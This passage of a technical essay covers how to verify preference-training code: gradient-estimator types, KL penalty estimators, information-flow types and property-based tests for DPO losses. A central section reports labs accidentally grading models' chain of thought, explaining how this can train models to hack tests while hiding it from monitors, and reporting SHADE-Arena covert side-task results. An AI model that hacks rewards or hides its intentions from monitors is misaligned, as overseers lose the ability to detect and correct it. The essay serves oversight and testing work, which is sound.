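ADEV's types can also reject some faulty estimators before a program runs. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024) uses the same types in a larger system built on ADEV. One type of real number, $\mathbb{R}$, allows only smooth operations, while another, $\mathbb{R}^*$, also allows comparisons such as "less than".

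For example, a program might draw $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and return a reward of 1 if $x$ is above zero. Reparameterisation, a common technique, writes $x$ as $\theta$ plus noise and differentiates through the sum. Because the reward is flat on both sides of zero, this gives a gradient of zero, although the true gradient at $\theta = 0$ is 0.399. In Becker and colleagues' language, reparameterised samples have the type $\mathbb{R}$, so comparing $x$ with zero causes a type error. Samples that use the score-function method have the type $\mathbb{R}^*$, which allows the comparison.

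The estimator type, `R~`, also prevents a mistake in squaring estimates. Suppose a developer wants to penalise the squared KL divergence, which is 0.037 in the two-response example, and squares $k_1$ for each sample. The average of those squares is 0.345, more than nine times the correct value. `R~` supports only operations that keep the average correct. For example, its multiplication draws two independent estimates instead of using one twice.

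*Trace types* and *guide types* address a different condition, that the policy and the reference can produce the same responses. The reverse KL is finite only if the reference can produce every response the policy can, and $k_3$ has the right average only if the policy can also produce every response the reference can. If the policy could never produce responses that make up 30% of the reference's probability, $k_3$ would be 0.3 too low on average.

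Trace types (Lew et al., 2020) record which random choices a program makes and what values each can take. Guide types (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) treat two programs as exchanging random choices and check that both follow the same protocol. Either system can reject a pair of programs whose possible choices don't match.

For ordinary preference training, these types would probably catch little, because both models normally share a vocabulary and give every token some probability. They might be more useful when a model learns from one with a different vocabulary. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens also breaks the condition for $k_3$, but a static type can't easily describe which tokens it discards, because that depends on numbers computed during the run.

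### From small languages to language models

Becker and colleagues' paper is about variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one, often by minimising the same reverse KL as preference training. Their system lets a user write the objective directly. A KL penalty uses three operations, once each: `sim` draws a sample and returns its probability density, `density` computes the density of a given sample under another program, and `E` takes the average.

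The automatically generated sampling and density code comes with a proof that it agrees with the original program. This guards against another bug, in which the code that samples and the code that computes log-probabilities implement slightly different policies. Large training runs often use separate engines for those two jobs, and the proof wouldn't cover an engine outside the language.

The original ADEV was a prototype written in a few dozen lines of Haskell. It used *forward mode*, which computes the effect of one direction of change at a time and is impractical for models with billions of weights. Becker and colleagues added *reverse mode*, the method used to train neural networks, and built a version in JAX that runs on graphics processors. They tested it on several generative models and found little overhead compared with handwritten gradient code.

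The main aim of *GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) is to make correct gradients less noisy. The system runs a program at two nearby parameter values with shared randomness, so that most of the noise cancels, and focuses computation on cases where the results differ. It reduced variance by a factor of up to 16 for a network queue, after allowing for running time, and improved on earlier methods by a factor of up to 370 in case studies from finance and biology.

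None of these three papers reports training a language model. Sampling a token is a discrete random choice, which fits their framework, so the main difficulty is probably engineering. Someone would have to connect a proved gradient rule to existing software for generating text and splitting a model across many processors.

The guarantees also have limits. The proofs for ADEV assume exact arithmetic, and those for continuous distributions need technical conditions that let a derivative move inside an average. The guarantees also cover only the objective the user wrote. Becker and colleagues note that if a user accidentally writes a program whose probabilities don't add up to one, their system will correctly estimate the gradient of an objective the user probably didn't intend.

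### When the bias is deliberate

A biased gradient can be intentional. GRPO's clip function discards some of the gradient to keep updates small, and a tool that required the exact gradient of the expected reward would reject the clipping. Developers might also prefer $k_3$ in the loss even if they know its gradient is biased.

In the two-response example, the value of $k_3$ has a variance of 0.038, compared with 0.307 for $k_1$, but its gradient has a variance of 0.203, about three times that of the $k_2$ gradient. Shah and colleagues also found high variance in the $k_3$ gradient in a small model where they could calculate the exact answer. The usual argument for $k_3$ is that its value varies less from sample to sample. That makes it a good choice for logging, but it is a weaker argument for using $k_3$ as a loss, because the optimizer uses the gradient.

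A better argument is that a developer may want the forward KL. It strongly penalizes the policy for assigning very low probability to responses that the reference gives, which could help preserve variety. It also trained stably in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

Tang and Munos nevertheless call the use of $k_3$ in the loss a bug rather than a design choice. Whether that is fair depends on which formula the code should match. GRPO's formula averages over responses from the older policy, whose weights are fixed. If $k_3$ is part of that formula, its derivative has only a path-wise part, and the code is correct. The mismatch is then between GRPO's formula and the KL-regularised objective it is meant to approximate. But *DeepSeekMath* writes the penalty as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and presents $k_3$ only as a way to estimate it, which supports Tang and Munos.

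A language such as ADEV can't determine which penalty is better, but it would make the choice explicit. A developer who wants the forward KL would have to write it as the objective. Even then, $k_3$ would not quite match it for responses longer than one token, because the forward KL over whole responses averages over text sampled from the reference model, while the training code uses text sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any standard KL divergence between whole responses. A developer could still use it, but would have to add it as an operation without a proof of unbiasedness, where a reviewer could see it.

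## Could types keep a model's reasoning out of its grader's input?

So far, the reward has been $r(x,y)$, a score for the whole response $y$. Many recent models write a chain of thought $h$ before their answer $a$, and their developers usually want a reward $r(x,a)$ that doesn't depend on $h$. If the code also passes $h$ to the grader, training optimizes a different objective. The gradient can be exact for that objective and every axis can be correctly named, so none of the checks described so far would find the mistake.

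In 2026, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), OpenAI and Google all disclosed that they had mistakenly included models' reasoning in their graders' input. This bug is alignment-relevant because it can make a model harder to oversee, even if the model's answers get no worse.

### Why developers leave reasoning unscored

A chain of thought often reveals what a model is trying to do. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers describe using GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more capable model still in training. A monitor that read the model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. But the paper found that models under enough training pressure learn to hide their intentions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gives this as the reason never to train on the reasoning.

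Under GRPO, giving the grader the chain of thought can train a policy to leave its misbehaviour out of that reasoning. Suppose a policy writes four solutions to a programming task, all four pass by tampering with the tests, and two of the chains of thought mention the tampering. A grader that receives only the answers and misses the tampering gives all four a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. A grader that also receives the reasoning gives a reward of 0 to the two responses that mention the tampering and 1 to the other two. Their advantages are then −1 and +1 respectively, so the update favours tampering without mentioning it.

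An honest solution in the same group would also earn a reward of 1, and training would then discourage some of the tampering. Showing the reasoning to a grader can therefore reduce both cheating and candour, and developers can't easily tell afterwards how much it reduced each.

### What the companies disclosed

In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a separate error in Opus 4.6's training that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end.

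Anthropic's next risk report, in August, gave new estimates and added more models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes these figures for the share of episodes with leaked reasoning that Anthropic trained on:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

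The two figures for Mythos Preview may differ because the later one counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing that almost all were gone. According to a news report on Webull, a trading platform, the 2.7% is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found errors of its own. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's disclosure and wrote *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, several recent models had trained with graders that had access to their reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses.

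Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), contains the clearest measurement of what such an error can do. Google analysed a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, although signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

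Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the exposure, so the exposure is the likely cause. However, a single pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### How much harm did released models suffer?

OpenAI's evidence suggests that the effect on its models was small. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' rewards. A score for how well the chain of thought can be monitored also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which grading put pressure on the reasoning, and found no change in the properties it measured. All but one of those experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

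Redwood Research mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have added about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to leave such statements out while its monitoring score stayed the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would involve 15 in every million responses. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.)

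OpenAI's comparison of graders is too coarse to rule this out. Graders without access to the reasoning might give different results 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect. Training runs are also now so large that even a tiny fraction of one could involve more training than most published experiments on this question. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying. It also noted that some of OpenAI's reassurances depend on unpublished evidence.

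The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview is less reassuring. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reported that success on runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In April the company did not know whether the leak had contributed. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so the rise alone doesn't identify the cause. By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

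The leak could matter even for office or interface tasks, where the reward depends on whether the model finished the job. Anthropic's reward code included preference models in some cases, and a preference model could easily give a lower score to a response whose reasoning contains a plan to cheat. If a fixed program checks the result, the leak plausibly matters little.

### Types that follow information

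Computer scientists have studied a very similar problem since the 1970s in programs that handle both secret and public data. In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed giving every piece of data a security class and allowing information to flow only from less secret classes to more secret ones. A year later, she and Peter Denning described how a compiler could check this before a program runs.

For a grader, two labels are enough, *visible* (0) and *hidden* (1). The prompt, the answer and the reward are visible, and the chain of thought is hidden. A value computed from several others takes the highest of their labels, so a text that joins the reasoning to the answer is hidden. The program may store the value of an expression $e$ in a variable $v$ only if

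$$\max\big(\mathrm{label}(e),\ \mathrm{label}(\text{context})\big) \le \mathrm{label}(v)$$

The context is needed because a program can leak information without copying it:

```python
if "skip the tests" in reasoning:
    reward = 0
else:
    reward = 1
```

Both assignments store a constant, which is visible (0). But the condition reads the reasoning, so both branches have a hidden context (1). The rule compares $\max(0,1)=1$ with the reward's label, 0, and rejects the program, which an ordinary type checker would accept.

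Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine turned these rules into a type system in 1996 and proved what it guarantees for a small programming language. If a program passes the check, changing its hidden inputs can't change its visible outputs. This property is called *noninterference*. For a reward function that receives the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, it means

$$r(x,h,a) = r(x,h',a) \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and } h'$$

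Their theorem compares runs that finish, and it does not cover information that leaks through a program's running time.

The equation only requires two chains of thought that end in the same answer to earn the same reward. It still allows the answer to depend on the reasoning and training to change the reasoning. GRPO applies each response's advantage to all of its tokens, including those in the chain of thought, so reasoning that tends to produce good answers becomes more likely. If a developer put the visible label on the whole GRPO loss instead of the reward, no correct program would pass, because the loss contains the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

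### Explicit exceptions

Developers sometimes want the reasoning to affect the reward, for example to penalise very long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because it had tended to mix several. A rule that always kept reasoning out of the grader's input would prohibit both.

Jif, an extension of Java that Andrew Myers and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can allow this. A Jif label names the owner of a piece of data and the people or programs that may read it. Only code that acts with the owner's authority can relax the label, using an operation called `declassify`. If the oversight team owned the chain of thought, an engineer who wanted a length penalty would need that team's authority to declassify the token count, and the text itself would remain hidden.

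Exceptions can also involve the choice of training data. Anthropic disclosed that filters with access to the chain of thought had selected some of the transcripts used to train Mythos Preview to imitate earlier models. Under Denning's rule, a filter's decision is as secret as the text it is based on, so using that decision to select training data would also require a `declassify`. A reviewer could then find both kinds of exception by searching the code for that word. The check would not help if a hurried engineer declassified the whole chain of thought.

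### A transcript type in Python

Most training code is in Python, and its usual type checkers don't follow information in this way. They can still enforce a simpler rule with nominal types, like the separate `Reward` and `Loss` used against flipped signs:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Hidden:
    text: str

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Visible:
    prompt: str
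    answer: str

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Transcript:
    visible: Visible
    reasoning: Hidden

def grade(v: Visible) -> Reward: ...

def score(t: Transcript) -> None:
    grade(t.visible)                              # accepted
    grade(t)                                      # rejected
    grade(Visible(t.visible.prompt, str(t)))      # accepted, but leaks
```

The second call makes the simplest version of the mistake by passing the whole transcript to the grader. A type checker such as mypy reports an error because `grade` accepts only a `Visible`. None of the companies has published its faulty code, so outsiders can't tell how many of the leaks came from this kind of mistake.

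The third call converts the transcript to plain text. Python's `str` includes every field of such an object, even the reasoning, and returns an ordinary string that fits the `answer` field. The programmer could make `str` leave out the reasoning, but `t.reasoning.text` would still return it. A language with information-flow types would reject the third call because the text would inherit the hidden label.

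Even those types stop tracking text once it leaves the program. A grader that is a large language model often runs on other machines, and the training code sends it a prompt as plain text. The transfer would have to preserve the labels, or the code that builds the prompt would have to accept only visible text.

As with swapped preference data, types can't help if the label is wrong from the start. A model generates its reasoning and answer as one sequence of tokens, usually with a marker between them, and a parser splits the sequence. If a length limit cuts off a response before the marker, a poorly written parser may treat everything as the answer. In a long task with many tool calls, a parser may remove the first block of reasoning and miss the later ones. In either case, the reasoning gets the type meant for answers.

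### Code and text outside the type

Many people write the tasks, or *environments*, used in a large training run, and these often have their own reward code. Anthropic's April leak affected only three kinds of task, which fits a mistake in a few environments better than one in the central training code, though the company didn't explain the cause in detail. A type in the central code can't prevent a leak if an environment grades its own plain-text copy of the conversation.

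A stricter design would have the central program remove the reasoning before any environment's reward code receives the transcript. The grader could then run as a separate process with no access to the original transcript. This relies more on the system's structure than on types, but a type such as `Visible` would document what may be passed to the grader and catch mistakes in the code that sends or receives it.

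Models also don't always keep their reasoning in the hidden field. Mythos Preview's user-facing output occasionally included text that resembled its reasoning. Graders are supposed to read that output, so training could teach the model to make such text more agreeable. Anthropic notes that this might carry over to the hidden reasoning and make the model less likely to reveal secrets there. Typing the fields wouldn't prevent this, because a type can record which field a sentence is in but not whether the sentence is reasoning.

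Redwood Research thinks similar side effects of training could plausibly rival those of the accidental grading. Training on outputs alone can change the chain of thought, and models trained on earlier models' transcripts can inherit those models' habits. It therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the reasoning.

The KL penalty is another source of pressure, and it doesn't involve a grader. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement-learning runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a programming environment. The model trained with a KL penalty did so with reasoning that did not match its output, while the model trained without one reasoned faithfully. This might happen because the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages such text wherever it appears. Two runs are too few to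 establish that explanation. But if it is right, even a grader that perfectly satisfies noninterference would not prevent the problem, and developers would have to exclude the reasoning tokens from the penalty.

### Changing only the reasoning

After Anthropic's disclosure, outside researchers proposed a test that needs no types. The test changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode, then runs the reward code again. If the reward changes, the reasoning has reached the grader. This is a kind of property-based test, which checks a general rule, here the noninterference equation, on many example inputs.

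It works on reward code written by anyone in any language. It can also find a faulty parser if it edits the raw response before the parser splits it. Like the types, it can't detect reasoning that the model has put in its answer, and it doesn't measure the pressure from a KL penalty.

Replacing one harmless chain of thought with another might leave the reward unchanged even if the grader reads both. Inserting a sentence such as "I will fake the result" is more likely to change the reward, and would be a better test of the rare statements that worry Redwood Research.

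Random variation is a bigger difficulty, because a language model may score the same response differently each time. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical grader whose score moves by one point out of ten in 1% of cases because it has seen the reasoning. If all those shifts went the same way, the average score would move by 0.01 points. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of one point, a test would need roughly 160,000 pairs of scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. An information-flow type would reject this grader's code without running it, because it prohibits any influence, however small.

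Developers can avoid the noise by checking what the grader receives instead of how it reacts. The researchers who proposed the test also suggested reading 100 random grader inputs. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 99.98%. If 0.01% do, as in the earlier Opus 4.6 error, the chance is 1%. At Anthropic's target of 0.1%, a 95% chance of seeing a leak would require about 3,000 random inputs. A program could search that many if the test first inserted a distinctive string into each chain of thought, but it would miss reasoning that reached the grader as a summary. Sampling a few episodes from every environment would find a fault confined to one small environment much sooner than sampling from the whole run.

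The same researchers guessed that a person could have found the leak in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks of work. They called these estimates speculative. Anthropic later found more leaks, which suggests the second estimate may have been optimistic.

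## What would a formal specification of a preference loss say?

A tester can check a grader by changing only a model's reasoning and rerunning the grader. This doesn't require knowing the right reward, because every correct grader obeys the same rule. Preference losses also obey rules of this kind, and a handful of these rules make a useful formal specification.

The DPO formula already completely specifies its loss, but a tester who retypes it can easily repeat the programmer's mistake. Smaller statements about the loss are easier to judge one at a time, and a tester can derive some of them from the purpose of training without looking at the formula.

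### Clauses for DPO and reward models

Let $\rho$ be the bracketed term in the DPO formula, so the margin is $z=\beta\rho$ and the loss is $L(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$. The earlier example pair has $\rho=2$, $\beta=0.1$ and $z=0.2$.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Start | If the policy equals the reference, the loss is $\log 2$ |
| Exchange | $L(z)-L(-z)=-z$ for every margin $z$ |
| Mask | The loss has zero gradient for every token that shouldn't count, and a nonzero gradient for every token that should |
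| Step | A small gradient step on one pair raises its $\rho$ |
| Shift (reward models) | Adding the same constant to both responses' rewards leaves the loss unchanged |

The start clause holds because $\rho=0$ when the policy and reference model are equal, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. It catches code that leaves out the reference model. With policy log-probabilities of −12 and −15, such code computes a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554 instead of 0.693. The clause misses code that swaps the preferred and rejected responses, because the swap only flips the sign of $\rho$, which is 0 at the start.

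The exchange clause follows from $\sigma(-z)=e^{-z}\sigma(z)$. To check it, the tester calls the loss function twice, exchanging the two responses on the second call. For the example pair, correct code returns 0.598 and then 0.798, a difference of −0.2. Swapped code returns the same numbers in the other order, a difference of +0.2. Code that omits $\beta$ gives a difference of −2. The tester has to compute $z$ independently of the code being tested, because swapped code also satisfies the clause when $z$ is its own reversed margin.

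The mask clause should refer to each token's log-probability as an input to the loss, because the loss does depend on the prompt, which the model reads to predict the response. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* shifts the tokens by one position, as Lambert's code does, so the output at the last prompt position predicts the first response token and should receive a gradient. A tester who forgot this shift would report correct code as faulty.

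For DPO, the clause is stricter than necessary. Both responses follow the same prompt, so if the code wrongly includes the prompt's log-probability, it cancels out of $\rho$. It doesn't cancel if the code averages over tokens, because the two responses can differ in length. Padding and text returned by a tool partway through a response don't cancel either. The tester should use the text itself to decide which tokens count. A test that used the code's own mask would miss the fault that Wen and colleagues found, where the mask left out the token that ends a response.

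The step clause comes from a short calculation. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of plain gradient descent changes $\rho$ by about

$$\Delta\rho \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\|\nabla\rho\|^2$$

which is positive whenever $\beta$ is positive and the gradient isn't zero. As a simplified example, treat the policy's two log-probabilities as numbers that the optimizer can adjust directly, with a learning rate of 1. Correct code moves them from −12 and −15 to −11.955 and −15.045, and $\rho$ rises from 2 to 2.09. Swapped code moves them the other way, and $\rho$ falls to 1.89. The log 2 check could never reveal this, because it looks only at the one point where both versions agree.

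A step check can pass even when the chosen response becomes less likely, because $\rho$ still rises if the rejected response loses probability faster. The DPO formula allows this, so any objection to it applies to the objective rather than the code.

The shift clause applies to reward models because their loss uses only the difference between two scores. It catches code that maps each score into a fixed range before subtracting. It catches more bugs if the constant added to both scores can differ from prompt to prompt. In the broadcasting example, the chosen scores were 5, 3 and 1, the rejected scores were 4, 2 and 0, and the faulty code compared every chosen response with every rejected one. Adding the same constant to all six scores doesn't change even the faulty loss, so this test misses the bug. Adding −4 to both scores in the first pair, −2 to those in the second and 0 to those in the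 third leaves the correct loss at 0.313 but lowers the faulty loss from 0.747 to 0.313.

### Which clause finds which bug

| Bug in DPO code | Start | Exchange | Mask | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss swaps chosen and rejected | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The minus sign before the logarithm is missing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The loss swaps policy and reference | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reference model is missing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
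| $\beta$ is missing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Someone sets $\beta$ to −0.1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Padding counts towards the loss | No | No | Yes | Usually not |
| The data loader swaps the responses | No | No | No | Yes, if the test starts from the raw record |
| The code uses $\log 2 - z/2$ instead of $-\log\sigma(z)$ | No | No | No | No |

The negative $\beta$ passes the exchange clause because the tester's margin uses the same $\beta$. Hugging Face's formula requires $\beta>0$, so a program could also reject a negative value as soon as it reads the settings.

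The last row shows a gap in the specification. A straight line satisfies all four clauses, but it pushes equally hard on pairs the model already gets right and pairs it gets wrong, whereas DPO pushes less as the margin grows. Requiring the slope to equal $-\sigma(-z)$ at every margin would close the gap. That requirement and the start clause determine $L$ completely, but the specification is then no simpler than the formula.

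Existing tests can be much weaker than any of these. Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's tests stored in August 2025, includes one that trains briefly and checks that a loss was recorded and that the model's weights changed. Code that swapped the chosen and rejected responses would pass this test. The programmer could turn it into a step check by training on a single pair with a small learning rate and measuring $\rho$ before and after.

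### Testing with generated inputs

The test that changes a model's reasoning is a property-based test. In the usual form of this method, the tester describes the permitted inputs and a property that should always hold, and a program searches for inputs that break it. QuickCheck popularised the method in Haskell, and Hypothesis offers it in Python:

```python
import math
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

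logp = st.floats(min_value=-10_000, max_value=0)

@given(c=logp, r=logp)
def test_start(c, r):
    assert math.isclose(dpo_loss(c, r, c, r), math.log(2))

@given(pc=logp, pr=logp, rc=logp, rr=logp)
def test_exchange(pc, pr, rc, rr):
    z = 0.1 * ((pc - rc) - (pr - rr))
    gap = dpo_loss(pc, pr, rc, rr) - dpo_loss(pr, pc, rr, rc)
    assert math.isclose(gap, -z, abs_tol=1e-6)
```

Here `dpo_loss` takes the policy's two log-probabilities and then the reference model's two, with the chosen response first in each pair. The tests assume double precision, since lower precision would need a looser tolerance.

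The wide range of inputs matters because testing only typical margins would miss some bugs. For example, at a margin of −1,000 the loss should be 1,000, but code that computes $\sigma(-1000)$ first gets zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The generator can choose settings as well as numbers, so random testing is well suited to finding settings that work separately but fail together. For GRPO, a specification could usefully require that changing one token's probability change the KL correction for that token only. In the TRL bug that Bajaj describes, one token's probability affected the correction for the whole response. This happened only when GRPO was combined with GSPO, so a test that kept the default settings would have passed. Matrenok and colleagues found the most bugs in libraries that try to serve the most users and use cases, and they blame the frequent addition of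 features.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of this on real Python code. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 inferred properties from the code and documentation of 100 popular packages, wrote Hypothesis tests and produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random 50 from the top-scoring 80% and judged 56% of them valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). They estimated the cost at about $10 per valid bug.

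One confirmed bug was in NumPy, a standard numerical library. Its function for sampling from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding, although the distribution contains none. This bug resembles the infinite loss above. But none of the bugs the paper describes was in a training objective, so the 56% doesn't predict how well the agent would do on preference losses.

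The agent's main difficulty was working out what the programmers wanted. In the `requests` library, it reported a bug because a class named `LookupDict` didn't behave like a Python dictionary, but a maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to behave like one. An agent reading TRL would have the same problem with the three ways to average a GRPO loss. Maaz and colleagues say programmers use this kind of testing less than ordinary examples because meaningful properties are hard to find. They are easier to find for preference losses than for most code, because preference losses start from a published formula.

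### Comparing two runs

The exchange and shift clauses are *metamorphic relations*, which describe how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. They are useful when nobody knows the correct output for either input. For example, a tester who doesn't know what loss a language model should have after training can still check that the loss doesn't depend on how many examples fit into memory at once.

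In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018), Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues measured how many bugs such relations catch. They used a tool that makes small changes to a program's code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and then trained the altered classifiers on both original and transformed images. A correct program should learn about equally well if, for example, the colour channels in every image are reordered.

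The relations caught 20 of 28 bugs, or 71%. That rate slightly overstates how well the method works, because 12 of the 28 were the same six bugs in two versions of a simple classifier, and all six made the program read labels from the wrong column. For the neural network, the relations caught 8 of 16. In one of those eight, the altered code subtracted a penalty from the loss instead of adding it, a kind of mistake also seen in preference training. Rotating and mirroring the images exposed the flipped sign, but reordering the colour channels didn't.

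*Mutation testing*, or inserting bugs on purpose, has given similar results elsewhere. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) reports that relations caught 29 of 44 inserted bugs. In both studies, a tool made the bugs by changing single lines. Bugs that people write may be harder to find.

Checking whether the trained model performs well is not a good substitute for checking the code against a specification. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes an experiment that inserted bugs into Weka, a library of older learning methods. Between 8% and 40% of the bugs changed the program's logic but left its performance statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

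Testing whole training runs also takes a lot of computing time. Dwarakanath and colleagues used 163 days of it, although they trained the neural network on only a tenth of its data. They also had to avoid graphics processors, because two identical runs on them gave different results. Testing the exchange and shift clauses requires only the loss function, and testing the step clause requires one update of a very small model.

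A broader set of checks can help engineers fix bugs as well as detect them. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) turned common rules about healthy training into automatic checks. Two engineers who used the resulting tool found and fixed 93% of the bugs in ten faulty programs. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study covered few programs and had no comparison group of engineers working without the tool.

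Some bugs need a separate relation to catch them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* describes a DeepSpeed bug that appears when the optimizer keeps its data in CPU memory to save GPU memory. DeepSpeed copied the gradients to the optimizer only for the first micro-batch, so with four micro-batches, each update ignored three quarters of the data. The step clause would miss this bug because it tests one pair, which fits in a single micro-batch. A tester would have to split a batch into two micro-batches and check that the update stays the same.

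### A slow version to compare with

A tester can also write a second implementation that is short, slow and easy to read, then run both versions on the same random inputs. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's RLHF Book course has suitable code for DPO. It subtracts the rejected log-probability from the chosen one for the policy, does the same for the reference model, and subtracts the second result from the first. The slow version could do this for one pair at a time, with ordinary loops and no padding. Most errors in masks, axes and aggregation would show up as differences between the two versions' outputs.

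Comparing two versions catches the straight-line loss, which the four clauses miss, and doesn't require the tester to think of a property. But the versions have to be independent. According to PyTorch, the DPO loss in its fine-tuning library torchtune is based on TRL's code. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because torchtune may have copied a mistake.

Shared components cause the same problem in a less obvious way. The DeepSpeed bug affected OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory whenever they used the faulty option, so comparing any two of them with that option on would have shown no difference. Verma writes that most reports of broken GRPO runs come from the interfaces between the trainer, the text-generation engine and the library that divides work between processors. A reference version of the loss function doesn't cover those interfaces.

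The usual independent check on a gradient is *finite differences*, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) recommends for machine-learning code. The tester moves an input slightly in both directions and divides the change in the loss by the distance between the two points. For the DPO example, moving $z$ by 0.01 each way gives a slope of −0.450, which matches $-\sigma(-0.2)$. The check is most useful for hand-optimised code such as Liger's, where a programmer may have written the gradient separately from the loss. The paper also warns that a large regularisation term can hide an error in the main loss, so a tester should check the reward and the KL penalty separately.

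A finite-difference check can't detect a swapped pair, because the computed gradient still matches the swapped loss. It also misses the $k_3$ error if the tester keeps the sampled responses fixed, since automatic differentiation treats them as fixed too.

### Translating a loss into logic

The clauses so far each describe one fact about a loss. Richardson and colleagues go further by translating the core of a preference loss into a logical formula and back.

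They treat each prediction as a statement that can be true or false. Let $M_c$ be the statement that the policy accepts the chosen response as valid, and $M_r$ the same for the rejected one. Each statement's weight is the probability the policy gives to that response, $p$ for $M_c$ and $q$ for $M_r$. To find the weight of a formula, they list every combination of truth values that satisfies it, multiply the weights within each combination, and add the results.

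The formula "if $M_r$, then $M_c$" means that the policy shouldn't accept the rejected response without accepting the chosen one. It is false only when $M_r$ is true and $M_c$ is false, a case with weight $q(1-p)$. The formula's weight is therefore $1-q(1-p)$, and the negative logarithm of that weight can serve as a loss. With $p=0.4$ and $q=0.2$, the loss is 0.128.

DPO doesn't fit this pattern. Even in the version without a reference model, called CPO, the loss depends on the ratio $p/q$. The researchers checked all 16 possible formulas over two statements and found none whose weight, divided by the weight of its negation, gives that ratio. They therefore use a *preference structure*, which has three parts:

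- a core formula $P$
- a condition $P_C$, which limits the combinations that count at all
- an addition $P_A$, which lists combinations that count for both responses

The winning side is then $(P \lor P_A)\land P_C$ and the losing side is $(\lnot P \lor P_A)\land P_C$, where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not".

To translate DPO, the procedure first sets aside $\beta$ and the function $-\log\sigma$, which leaves $\rho$. It writes $\rho$ as one logarithm:

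$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)\;\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}$$

Each probability becomes a statement and each multiplication becomes "and". With $R_c$ and $R_r$ for the reference model's statements, the top is $W = M_c\land R_r$ and the bottom is $V = R_c\land M_r$. A general construction then gives

$$P = (V\to W),\qquad P_C = V\lor W,\qquad P_A = V\land W$$

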